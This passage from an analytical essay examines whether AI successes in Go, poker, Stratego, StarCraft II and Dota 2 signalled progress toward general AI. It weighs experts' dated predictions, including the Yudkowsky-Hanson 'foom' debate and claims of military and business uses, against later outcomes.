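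Nielsen gave the most careful version of this view. He thought AlphaGo mattered as one example of a wider development, in which neural networks were learning to recognise patterns that nobody could write down as rules. He warned against concluding that general AI was near because computers, which could already do logic, now seemed to have intuition too. "Intuition" covers many different abilities, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others. He asked whether machines might soon capture some of the judgement involved in writing proofs, stories and good explanations. By 2026 they could write all three, which supports his focus on the wider development.

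John Langford of Microsoft Research was more sceptical. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, he rejected the suggestion that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs, and doubted that AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to board games where Monte Carlo tree search had worked less well. That doubt proved wrong in 2017, when AlphaZero succeeded at chess, one of those games. His larger point held up better, because the language models that later showed broad competence depended on new network designs and a different kind of training.

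### General methods are not general systems

Brundage distinguished a *general method for building narrow systems* from a *method for building general systems*, and argued that progress on one need not mean much progress on the other. This distinction best explains why AlphaGo impressed so many experts without producing a general machine. He was replying to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had contrasted AlphaGo's general-purpose techniques with Deep Blue's hand-built chess knowledge. Brundage largely accepted that contrast, although he pointed out that AlphaGo still contained some hand-built features.

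AlphaZero, which came out almost two years later, used a separate network for each game. Learning a hundred games would therefore require a hundred rounds of training, and the last would be no easier than the first. In its Atari work, DeepMind likewise used one design but trained a new network for every game. A general system would carry over what it had learned, so that after ninety-nine games it would pick up the hundredth quickly. Brundage wrote that there had not yet been a breakthrough in this kind of transfer comparable to AlphaGo.

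A general system could handle every task by training a new AlphaZero for each one, but only if it could first work out what the rules of a game supply: the task, a way to simulate it and a definition of winning. Working these out is most of the problem in a task such as calming an angry customer. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* predicted that machines would replace people in any well-defined task, but much ordinary work is not well defined.

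The distinction also shows how much AlphaGo should have changed forecasts of general AI in 2016. A strong Go program was likely to appear soon after a large company invested in one, whether general AI was near or far, so the likelihood ratio for the nearness claim was not much above 1. A system that learned one task and then did well at many unrelated ones would have justified a much larger revision. Brundage still took AlphaGo as evidence that neural networks improve with more data and computing power, and that human level is not a natural stopping point. Both lessons also held for language models.

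### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden jumps

Yudkowsky also used AlphaGo in an older argument with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 the two had debated whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because a single insight into how to build a mind might matter more than anything else. Hanson expected abilities to accumulate slowly, as many firms built and traded specialised components.

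In his essay on the Lee match, Yudkowsky argued that Go had followed his pattern, since DeepMind had overtaken every other maker of Go programs without buying components from any of them. AlphaGo Zero strengthened his case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. On Hanson's view, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he argued that if even general AI was supposed to develop slowly and piece by piece, narrow AI should not have been moving this fast.

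Hanson replied that the debate was about abilities as broad as the whole economy. He argued that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software still combined such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think the next few tools would change that. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

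They disagreed mainly about whether Go was a good model for the rest of the world. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison might fail, because Go is a closed system in which a program can practise without limit, whereas the real world might be full of facts that take a long time to learn. He asked anyone who relied on this difference to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

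The evidence since then has gone against parts of both positions. General models acquired broad knowledge within a few years, using fairly uniform networks rather than thousands of traded components, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, also judges him right about Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense facts that modern language models do not need. But the models got their knowledge mainly from text that people had written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Several companies have also built models of similar strength, so no single insight has put one project far ahead, as DeepMind was in Go. A commenter in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, an online discussion from March 2016, was closer to right on this point, concluding that AI research was more incremental and predictable than people had thought and that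 a sudden leap from somebody's garage was probably not the main danger.

### The sceptics

In March 2016, the month of the Lee match, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought "superintelligence" would arrive. He used Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. BioEdge quotes one fellow who thought "centuries most likely".

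Etzioni presented the result as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell, who had taken part, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They pointed out that the survey covered only timing. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried anyway. The survey is also weak evidence of AlphaGo's effect, because nobody had asked the fellows the same question before the match. It does show that AlphaGo's victory had not persuaded these researchers that superintelligence was close. The 10-year period ended in March 2026, and no AI system yet meets Bostrom's definition, so the fellows who ruled out superintelligence within that time were right, but it is too early to judge the longer forecasts.

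Jean-Christophe Baillie, founder of the technology company Novaquark, raised a different objection. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), he argued that a general AI must make sense of the world for itself, whereas the designers of programs like AlphaGo supply all the meaning. Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017) summarises his conclusion as "there is no AI without robotics". His description of AlphaGo was fair, since the program had no concept of Go as a game or of Lee as a person. But his conclusion about robotics has held up poorly, because language models became competent across many subjects by training mostly on text, without bodies. Baillie could answer that they still do not understand what they write, but then his claim would no longer be a prediction about what machines can do.

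The table compares the main claims with what had happened by late 2026.

| Claim | Author | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs will pass the best humans in four years | Yamashita | 2011 | Nearly right; one year too early |
| Go programs need about another ten years | Coulom; Bostrom, if the trend continued | 2014 | Wrong by about eight years |
| Superhuman Go will take five years at most | Bowling | 2015 | Right |
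| AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, is a sign that general AI may be near | Yudkowsky | January 2016 | Right that progress would be fast, but he gave no date, and broad competence came from language models |
| The techniques will work beyond Go | Rossi | January 2016 | Right for chess and shogi by 2017 |
| AlphaGo shows progress on general methods for narrow systems, not on general systems | Brundage | Early 2016 | Right; AlphaZero needed a new network for every game |
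| Neural networks may come to capture the judgement behind proofs and stories | Nielsen | March 2016 | Right |
| Superintelligence will not arrive within ten years | All 80 AAAI fellows who replied | March 2016 | Right |
| General AI requires robotics | Baillie | March 2016 | Probably wrong; language models gained broad competence without bodies |
| One project with a key insight can leap far ahead of the rest | Yudkowsky | 2016–2017 | Right for Go; has not happened in general AI |
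| Simple general tools will not be enough, and human-level AI may take centuries | Hanson | 2017 | Looks wrong on both counts, though no single system has outgrown the rest of the world |

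## Did success at poker lead to strategic skill outside the card table?

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, much as each side in business or war usually knows things that the other does not. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the makers of poker programs had a better argument for practical use than the makers of Deep Blue or AlphaGo. They claimed that the algorithms behind a poker program might help with a task like negotiating a contract, though nobody expected the program itself to negotiate one.

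### Why hidden information changes the problem

Suppose Anna and Ben have reached the last bet of a poker hand, with 100 chips in the pot. Anna knows whether her cards are certain to win or worthless, and she may bet another 100. Ben sees only the bet, and must fold or pay 100 to call. If Anna is bluffing, calling wins him 200 chips, and if she isn't, it costs him 100. When a fraction x of Anna's bets are bluffs, calling earns Ben on average

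200x − 100(1 − x) = 300x − 100

This is zero when x is one third. If Anna bluffs less often than that, Ben should always fold, so she wins only the pot with her good cards. If she bluffs more often, he should always call, and she loses money by bluffing. She therefore does best when one bet in three is a bluff, chosen at random so that Ben cannot see a pattern. Ben should call half the time, because Anna risks 100 chips to win 100 when she bluffs.

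Neither player can now gain by being the only one to change strategy, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

The example also shows why AlphaGo's kind of search cannot be applied directly to poker. AlphaGo's value network gives each board position one number. But when Anna bets with worthless cards, she wins 100 chips if Ben believes she never bluffs and loses 100 if he believes she always bluffs. The cards are the same in both cases, so a program cannot value the position without estimating what each side believes.

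### Learning from regret

Regret matching is a simple way to find good random mixtures. After each round, the program works out how much better each alternative action would have done than the one it chose. It adds these differences, called regrets, to a running total R for each action. It then picks its next action with

probability of an action = R⁺ for that action / sum of R⁺ over all actions

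where R⁺ is the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The program therefore next plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. If it picks scissors and loses to rock, it adds 1 to the total regret for rock and 2 to the total for paper. The totals are then 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are one sixth, one half and one third.

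When two copies of the program play each other, each keeps changing its mixture in response to the other's. But each copy's average mixture over time approaches the equilibrium, which is one third for every action.

A poker hand involves several decisions, and a player cannot see the opponent's cards. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, which University of Alberta researchers and a colleague introduced in 2007, therefore keeps separate regrets for each situation the player can distinguish, based on the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It weights each regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's play would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it. The inventors proved that reducing the regret in each situation separately also reduces it for the whole game. In two-player poker, the average strategy then approaches an equilibrium.

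Michael Bowling's group at Alberta used a faster version to essentially solve two-player *limit* hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Spice writes in *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning* that the resulting strategy was so close to perfect that a person could play against it for a lifetime without showing a statistically significant advantage.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

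No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which creates far too many situations for a program to store regrets for each. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, recalculated its strategy at every turn by looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of the situations after that. Unlike AlphaGo's value network, DeepStack's network took as input a probability for every hand that each player might hold.

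Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which first solved a simplified version of poker and then worked out more detailed strategies for the later rounds during play. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) describes how Libratus also repaired weaknesses during the competition, based on how its opponents had played. Brown and Sandholm then worked with Facebook to build Pluribus, which combined self-play with a short search and played against five opponents at once.

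The table gives margins in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Program | Professional opponents | Hands | Margin per 100 hands | Computing for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (played 2016) | 33, from 17 countries | 44,852 | 49 big blinds | More than 1.5 million processor-core hours |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | About 15 | More than 15 million core hours |
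| Pluribus (2019) | 13, five at a time | 10,000 | About 5, after a correction for luck | 12,400 core hours; under $150 |

Professionals consider winning 5 big blinds per 100 hands a good margin. A player who folded every hand of a two-player game would lose 75 per 100 hands, and DeepStack's opponents lost about two thirds as much. This suggests that many of them were weak at this form of poker. Only 11 completed the 3,000 hands the researchers had requested. Libratus provides much stronger evidence of superhuman play. Spice (2018), in *CSD's Sandholm, Brown To Receive Minsky Medal*, reports that it beat each of its four opponents and won more than $1.8 million in chips.

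Pluribus's margin was only about twice its standard error, so luck is a more serious alternative explanation for its win. Equilibrium strategies also lose their guarantee with more than two players, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results. It still used remarkably little compute. Business Chief's *Pentagon spends $10mn on poker playing AI Libratus* reports that Libratus used 15 million core hours, about 1,200 times what Pluribus needed.

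### What the makers predicted

Sandholm said in 2018 that superhuman poker was "a tipping point toward applications", because most real settings involve several parties and incomplete information. Carnegie Mellon's announcement listed business negotiation, cybersecurity, finance, strategic pricing and military uses. The university argued that Libratus had computed its strategy from the rules, without human poker data, so the technology could apply to any number of hidden-information games. Sandholm had already founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, with exclusive licences to the technology.

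Pluribus prompted similar claims. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* called the research extremely relevant to problems involving several parties, such as cybersecurity and defence.

Learning from the rules alone is an advantage over Deep Blue's hand-built chess knowledge, but it helps only where someone can write the rules down. In a business negotiation, either side can make an offer that nobody had considered, and neither may know how much the other values a deal. Both can also gain from an agreement, so an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player against every opponent. Even within a game, bargaining in words required more than poker methods. Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the board game Diplomacy, also needed a language model.

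Military war games are a closer match to poker because they have opposing sides and a simulator can supply the moves and outcomes. Sandholm said his approach could handle decisions in a simulated physical space, such as where to place military units, according to iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military*. The quality of such a system's advice still depends on how well the simulator represents a war.

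### What came of the military and business claims

The American military bought the technology. Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*, citing Wired, reports that Strategy Robot received a two-year Army contract worth up to $10 million in August 2018. HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, a public contract listing, records a further $2.7 million from the Air Force Research Laboratory for work between December 2020 and August 2022. In the project's abstract, the company complained that military planners relied on simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel" and explored few of the strategies open to each side. It also said it had been working on a planning problem for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018.

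These contracts show that the claims persuaded military customers, but not that the software produced better plans. HigherGov marks the Air Force contract as complete but gives no results, and Sandholm declined to discuss the company's projects with Wired. Secrecy is normal in defence work, so the lack of reported results is not evidence of failure either. Quartz reported that the makers of Pluribus said they would not apply its code to defence.

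A later request for proposals gives some indirect evidence. In May 2026 the Pentagon sought software that would use self-play to find approximate equilibria in large hidden-information war games. Bidders had to have a mature prototype already and provide measured results against teams of expert human planners, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026). Officials evidently thought that such a prototype might exist, but they were still looking for one nearly eight years after the first Army contract, which suggests that the earlier work had not met the whole need.

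The commercial predictions have even less public support. Strategic Machine has offered its methods for negotiation, pricing, finance and cybersecurity, but it does not appear to have published a trial in which they beat experienced people or existing software. Without such a trial, outsiders cannot judge whether the methods work beyond poker.

Sandholm's major practical successes came from research other than his poker work. His algorithms have matched donors and patients in the American national kidney exchange since 2010, according to the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*, and an earlier company of his ran auctions worth $60 billion. The kidney algorithm searches for the best combination of compatible pairs, a problem that involves no opponent or bluffing, and it was in use seven years before Libratus won.

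### How far the methods reached among games

The board game Stratego is a clearer test than the defence contracts because the results are public. If the poker methods suited many hidden-information games, they should have worked for Stratego, where each player hides the identity of 40 pieces.

The search methods in the poker programs did not carry over to Stratego. They track a probability for each hand a player might hold, but Stratego allows far too many arrangements of pieces for any computer to list. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the later program Ataraxos, as saying that techniques from games like poker "definitely could not scale in this setting".

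*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego from scratch by combining game theory with reinforcement learning, without using search. During training, DeepNash was penalized for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once its play settled down, the new strategy became the reference and the process began again. This kept it from cycling endlessly through strategies that beat one another, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online games against people, but it did not surpass the best players.

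Ataraxos, which beat the champion Pim Niemeijer in 2025, brought search back. Sokota and colleagues made three main changes:

- **Steadier learning.** Training began with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, and gradually reduced both. The latest strategy was then good enough to use, so the program did not need to average its past strategies as counterfactual regret minimisation does.
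- **Sampled beliefs.** A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where the right answers were available. Ataraxos could then draw a limited number of likely arrangements instead of listing them all.
- **A new kind of search.** Ataraxos tried each candidate move against the sampled arrangements, playing up to 40 turns ahead. It used the results to make one more training update, which applied only to the current decision. This took 1.26 seconds a move on average.

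Ataraxos's main training run took a week on 16 graphics processors, with about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost and one thirtieth of its practice games. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos's play but won only once. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 Stratego world championship.

This is good evidence that methods transfer between games, especially as the same techniques also worked for Hanabi and dou dizhu. But the programs that won at poker used different methods. Another project, which shared several researchers with Ataraxos, tested the old assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose reinforcement learning in hidden-information games. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports that the general-purpose methods sometimes did better. Sandholm's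 later work also needed new techniques, including an improved search method for Obscuro, the first superhuman program for a form of chess in which players cannot see the whole board (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026).

Ataraxos also depended on a simulator that its makers wrote for Stratego to process about 10 million board updates a second. Nobody has a comparably fast and accurate simulator of a company's rivals or a hostile army. When Nature published the Ataraxos results in September 2026, Zewe wrote that the system could be adapted to business negotiations and cybersecurity, and might someday help with military manoeuvres. In 2018, Carnegie Mellon had listed all three as uses for Libratus.

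## Did StarCraft and Dota 2 show that machines could plan over long periods?

A game of StarCraft II takes thousands of decisions, compared with a few bets in a hand of poker, and a choice in the first minute can decide a battle ten minutes later. After Go, DeepMind chose StarCraft II and OpenAI chose Dota 2, partly to find out whether reinforcement learning could handle such delays. If it could, machines would have another of the abilities needed for dangerous planning. OpenAI (2018) also hoped that systems able to master complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games".

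A player can win a long game with habits that pay off many minutes later, yet be unable to work out a new plan when those habits fail. OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar clearly learned such habits, but the evidence that they could form new plans is much weaker.

### What made the games hard

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and strengths. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete to destroy a particular structure in the enemy base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Both games run in real time and hide from each side the parts of the map that its units and buildings cannot see.

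*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical Dota game at 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted about 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. In StarCraft II, the bigger problem is the number of options. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) estimates that this gives about 10^26 choices at each step, so looking two steps ahead would mean considering about 10^52 sequences. Both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, chose each action with a neural network that took in what the program had observed so far, without using tree search.

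### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five started with random play and learned through self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. By OpenAI's count, it played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months.

A win after 45 minutes of Dota 2 gives little information about which of 20,000 actions led to it. OpenAI therefore also rewarded intermediate successes, such as collecting gold and killing enemy heroes. When its researchers rewarded only wins and losses in a simpler one-on-one version of the game, training was about ten times slower. The intermediate rewards drew on the designers' knowledge of what leads to victory, so the system did not have to learn across the whole delay between an action and the final result.

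The rest depended on how much weight training gave to the future. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1, called the discount factor, γ. Berner and colleagues convert it into a time horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

With a step length T of 0.133 seconds and a discount factor γ of 0.9993, the horizon H is about three minutes. A reward that far away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 12 minutes away counts for about 2%. The researchers took an agent trained with this horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank.

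This is the project's best evidence that reinforcement learning can connect actions with distant consequences. The result surprised OpenAI, which had expected long horizons to require fundamentally new methods. But 12 minutes is about a quarter of a typical game, and hand-written rules decided what order heroes bought items and learned abilities in. A participant in *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot, aims to beat world*, an online discussion from 2018, complained that the restrictions removed much of the game's long-term planning, including choosing heroes and items to suit the opposing team.

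### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind could not train its StarCraft agent starting from random play. Once a program has learned to fight with ground troops, trial and error steers it away from aircraft, because using them well takes thousands of correct steps and a clumsy attempt loses to the ground army. In a simplified experiment, an agent trained without human games ended up weaker than StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent.

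AlphaStar learned first by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepMind penalised it for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's opening.

To keep self-play from going in circles, a risk in Stratego too, DeepMind set up a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents tried to beat everyone. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. A main agent chose many of its opponents from past players, with weights of

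(1 − x)^p

where x is its chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly it concentrates on hard ones. If p is 2 and it beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. It would then play about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

### The matches

| Date | Program and opponent | Result | Main conditions |
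|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five against five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 | Limited heroes; the audience chose the program's heroes for the game it lost |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five against professionals at The International, Dota's world championship | Lost | Limited heroes |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar against Dario "TLO" Wünsch | Won 5–0 | One map; Protoss only, which was not TLO's usual race |
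| December 2018 | AlphaStar against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | Won 5–0 | One map; Protoss only |
| January 2019 | AlphaStar against MaNa | Lost 0–1 | A less-trained version that had to move a camera around the map |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five against OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | 17 of 117 heroes; some items banned |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five against the public | Won 99.4% of 7,257 games | Open online games over four days |
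| Summer 2019 | AlphaStar against online players | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | All three races; four maps; a camera and limits on speed |

OG, the Dota 2 champions, were not clearly the best team in the world when they lost to OpenAI Five. Irpan (2019) pointed out in *OpenAI Finals* that one ranking placed them about 11th. He thought this mattered little, because OpenAI Five had gone from semi-professional to professional strength mostly through more training time.

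OpenAI Five's public games are a better test of whether people could find a strategy its training had not prepared it for. Even excluding the 3,140 wins in which players abandoned the game, its win rate was 99.0%. But *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that 29 teams beat it and that one of them won ten games in a row. At least one team had apparently found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly.

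AlphaStar's online ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. TLO's rating was about 6,336. Vinyals and colleagues give the chance of winning as Φ(d/568), where d is the rating gap and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The formula gives AlphaStar a 46% chance against TLO with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. AlphaStar was playing at a professional level, but not a superhuman one. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

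AlphaStar's opponents also did not know they were playing against it, and DeepMind did not test how well it would do against people who could study its play over many games.

### Did AlphaStar win by planning or by clicking?

StarCraft rewards speed as well as strategy. A player who controls each soldier separately can beat a larger army, and professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute. After the first matches, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for the professional player MaNa. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

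*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for AI Impacts, showed why the averages were misleading. Early in one game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute by switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving either a new command. AlphaStar's peak in that game, 495, came in a decisive battle, when nearly every action mattered. Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. They usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar exceeded 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions, without wasted clicks. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the result, although he had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat.

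AlphaStar could also see everything its units saw at once, while MaNa had to move a camera around the map. MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that used a camera, but that version had trained for only a week, so its loss does not show how much the wider view had helped.

DeepMind then made the online version use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who advised the team and co-wrote the final paper, said that AlphaStar no longer felt superhuman. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) found that some advantages remained. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar took fewer actions than its opponents overall, but about 58% more useful ones, excluding camera movements. It never misclicked, and it could still select its own off-screen units.

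To judge whether a machine can plan, we have to separate good strategy from quick execution, because quick execution can make up for a bad strategy. In an online discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player objected to discounting speed, arguing that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. That is a fair description of the game, but it doesn't separate strategy from execution.

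Reflexes probably mattered less in Dota. OpenAI slowed its program's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds in 2018 and saw no evidence that it played differently. Critics objected more to what the program could see. It read the health of every visible unit at once, whereas a person has to click on units one at a time.

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest between a human and a machine can be unequal: what each side sees, how it acts, how much it has practised, what knowledge it starts with, its computing power, its emotions and its common sense. Common sense usually favours people, who know before playing that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth collecting. Canaan and colleagues argue that only an artificial system almost identical to a human could compete on completely equal terms, and that no win at a single game can establish human-level intelligence.

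### Did AlphaStar understand cause and effect?

In late 2019 a critic who had followed professional StarCraft argued that AlphaStar was a major advance for reinforcement learning but not for general AI. It executed a few standard strategies and controlled its units extremely well, but it seldom adapted to what its opponent was doing. The critic attributed this to an inability to reason, "If I do this, they could do that, so I should do something else." League training partly substituted for such reasoning, since agents with a poor answer to some strategy lost and changed, but covering as many strategies as people consider would take far too much computing power. The critic thought that known forms of reinforcement learning could imitate the results of causal reasoning but never achieve it.

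In one game, AlphaStar trapped its own new units behind its factories. Terran factories can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then began rebuilding it before the units could get out. Its Zerg agents relied on early attacks that a prepared opponent could easily stop, so its Protoss and Terran agents had never practised against a Zerg player who built up for a long game, and they were weaker against people who played that way.

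Liu found a similar failure when he studied AlphaStar's recorded games. For several minutes, AlphaStar's army repeatedly attacked a position defended by Lurkers, retreating each time after taking losses. Lurkers are invisible without a detecting unit, which AlphaStar could have built but never did. A person who understood why the soldiers were dying would have looked for a way to see the Lurkers.

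The critic and other observers later corrected parts of this case:

- **Scouting.** One observer had said that AlphaStar did not check which buildings its opponent had. After DeepMind's researchers discussed some of the games, he accepted that it did, though not well.
- **The trapped units.** That game came from a version midway through training. The final version was only slightly stronger, however, so it may well have made similar mistakes.
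- **Walls.** Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that exploiter agents had taught AlphaStar to wall off its base, by slipping through any gap.
- **Top players.** The critic had thought DeepMind was giving up before it could challenge the best. A newer version then beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1. He played without his own equipment or a warm-up, and another player in the same conditions won seven of ten games against it. In the game AlphaStar lost, it failed to wall off its base and kept building the same units after they had stopped working.

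These corrections make AlphaStar look stronger, but its main weakness remains. Korzekwa had concluded from the earlier matches that either AI could plan far ahead and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft required less of those abilities than people had assumed. The later games support the second possibility. AlphaStar got most of its strategies from human games, and its precise control made up for many of its mistakes. The requirement claim therefore failed for StarCraft, as it had for chess and Go.

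### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the critic's explanation. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network could play Go at a professional level without search, in positions it had never seen. He asked what would count as causal reasoning if that did not. He regarded causal reasoning as one more kind of computation that training could eventually find.

Christiano mainly asked how large a network would need to be to match a person. He estimated that AlphaStar's network had about 80 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. His best guess was that matching a person would take between a trillion and a quadrillion. He also asked whether such a network could learn by copying people, which would take much less compute than reinforcement learning alone.

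Another participant objected that AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from the results of tree search, which was not possible in StarCraft. The reply was that search made learning faster and steadier, perhaps by a factor of ten, but did not change what a network could learn.

Evidence from larger models has since supported Christiano on the central point. Language models learn first by copying human text and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning. They have no separate component built for causal reasoning, but they can read an unfamiliar program, work out why it fails and predict what a change will do. The critic later extended the argument to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which also seemed to lack a causal model of the world, but later models overcame that limitation.

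Some published models now have about a trillion parameters, the bottom of Christiano's range, but size was only part of the explanation. Learning from human text was just as important, and models also reason better when they write out intermediate steps, which AlphaStar could not do. The critic was right that AlphaStar was a poor strategist, and nobody has shown that a larger league of StarCraft agents would have fixed this. The mistake was to treat the weakness as a limit on what training could produce.

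### What the companies expected, and what followed

DeepMind expected AlphaStar's techniques to help with predictions over long sequences, and gave weather, climate and language as examples. It also thought that league training could make AI safer by exposing failures before people did. In a second post that October, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind repeated the safety claim and said it expected the methods to apply to many other domains, but did not name any.

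Language processing and weather forecasting did advance, but mostly through other methods. AlphaStar had borrowed from language research, including the attention mechanism central to today's language models. DeepMind's later weather models learn from decades of past weather and don't use a league of competing agents, as AlphaStar did. The direct successors that Liu describes, SCC and TStarBot-X, also play StarCraft, and SCC beat professionals in 2020.

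Berner and colleagues made the narrower prediction that their methods would work in any two-sided contest that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Few jobs outside games meet that condition. However, OpenAI's robotics team used a related technique, varying the conditions in its simulations much as the Dota team did, to help skills learned there carry over to real robots.

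OpenAI said in 2018 that it would ultimately judge the Dota system by its use in real-world tasks. It does not appear to have found such a use for the trained network, so the claim that the system itself would transfer failed. The claim that the method would transfer did better, since OpenAI later used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to train language models to follow instructions.

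## How accurate were dated forecasts about games and about general AI?

People still quote Simon's ten-year forecast for chess because it was bold and badly wrong, and Yamashita's four-year forecast for Go because it was nearly right. We can't learn much from either about how well experts forecast in general, since people forget dull or vague predictions.

Retelling has also distorted some well-known early forecasts, which Muehlhauser (2016) traced to their sources. Writers often repeat Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years,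 but Minsky denied having said it. Opinion among computer scientists was more cautious. In a 1972 poll of 67 of them, 42% thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away, and only 27% expected them within 20.

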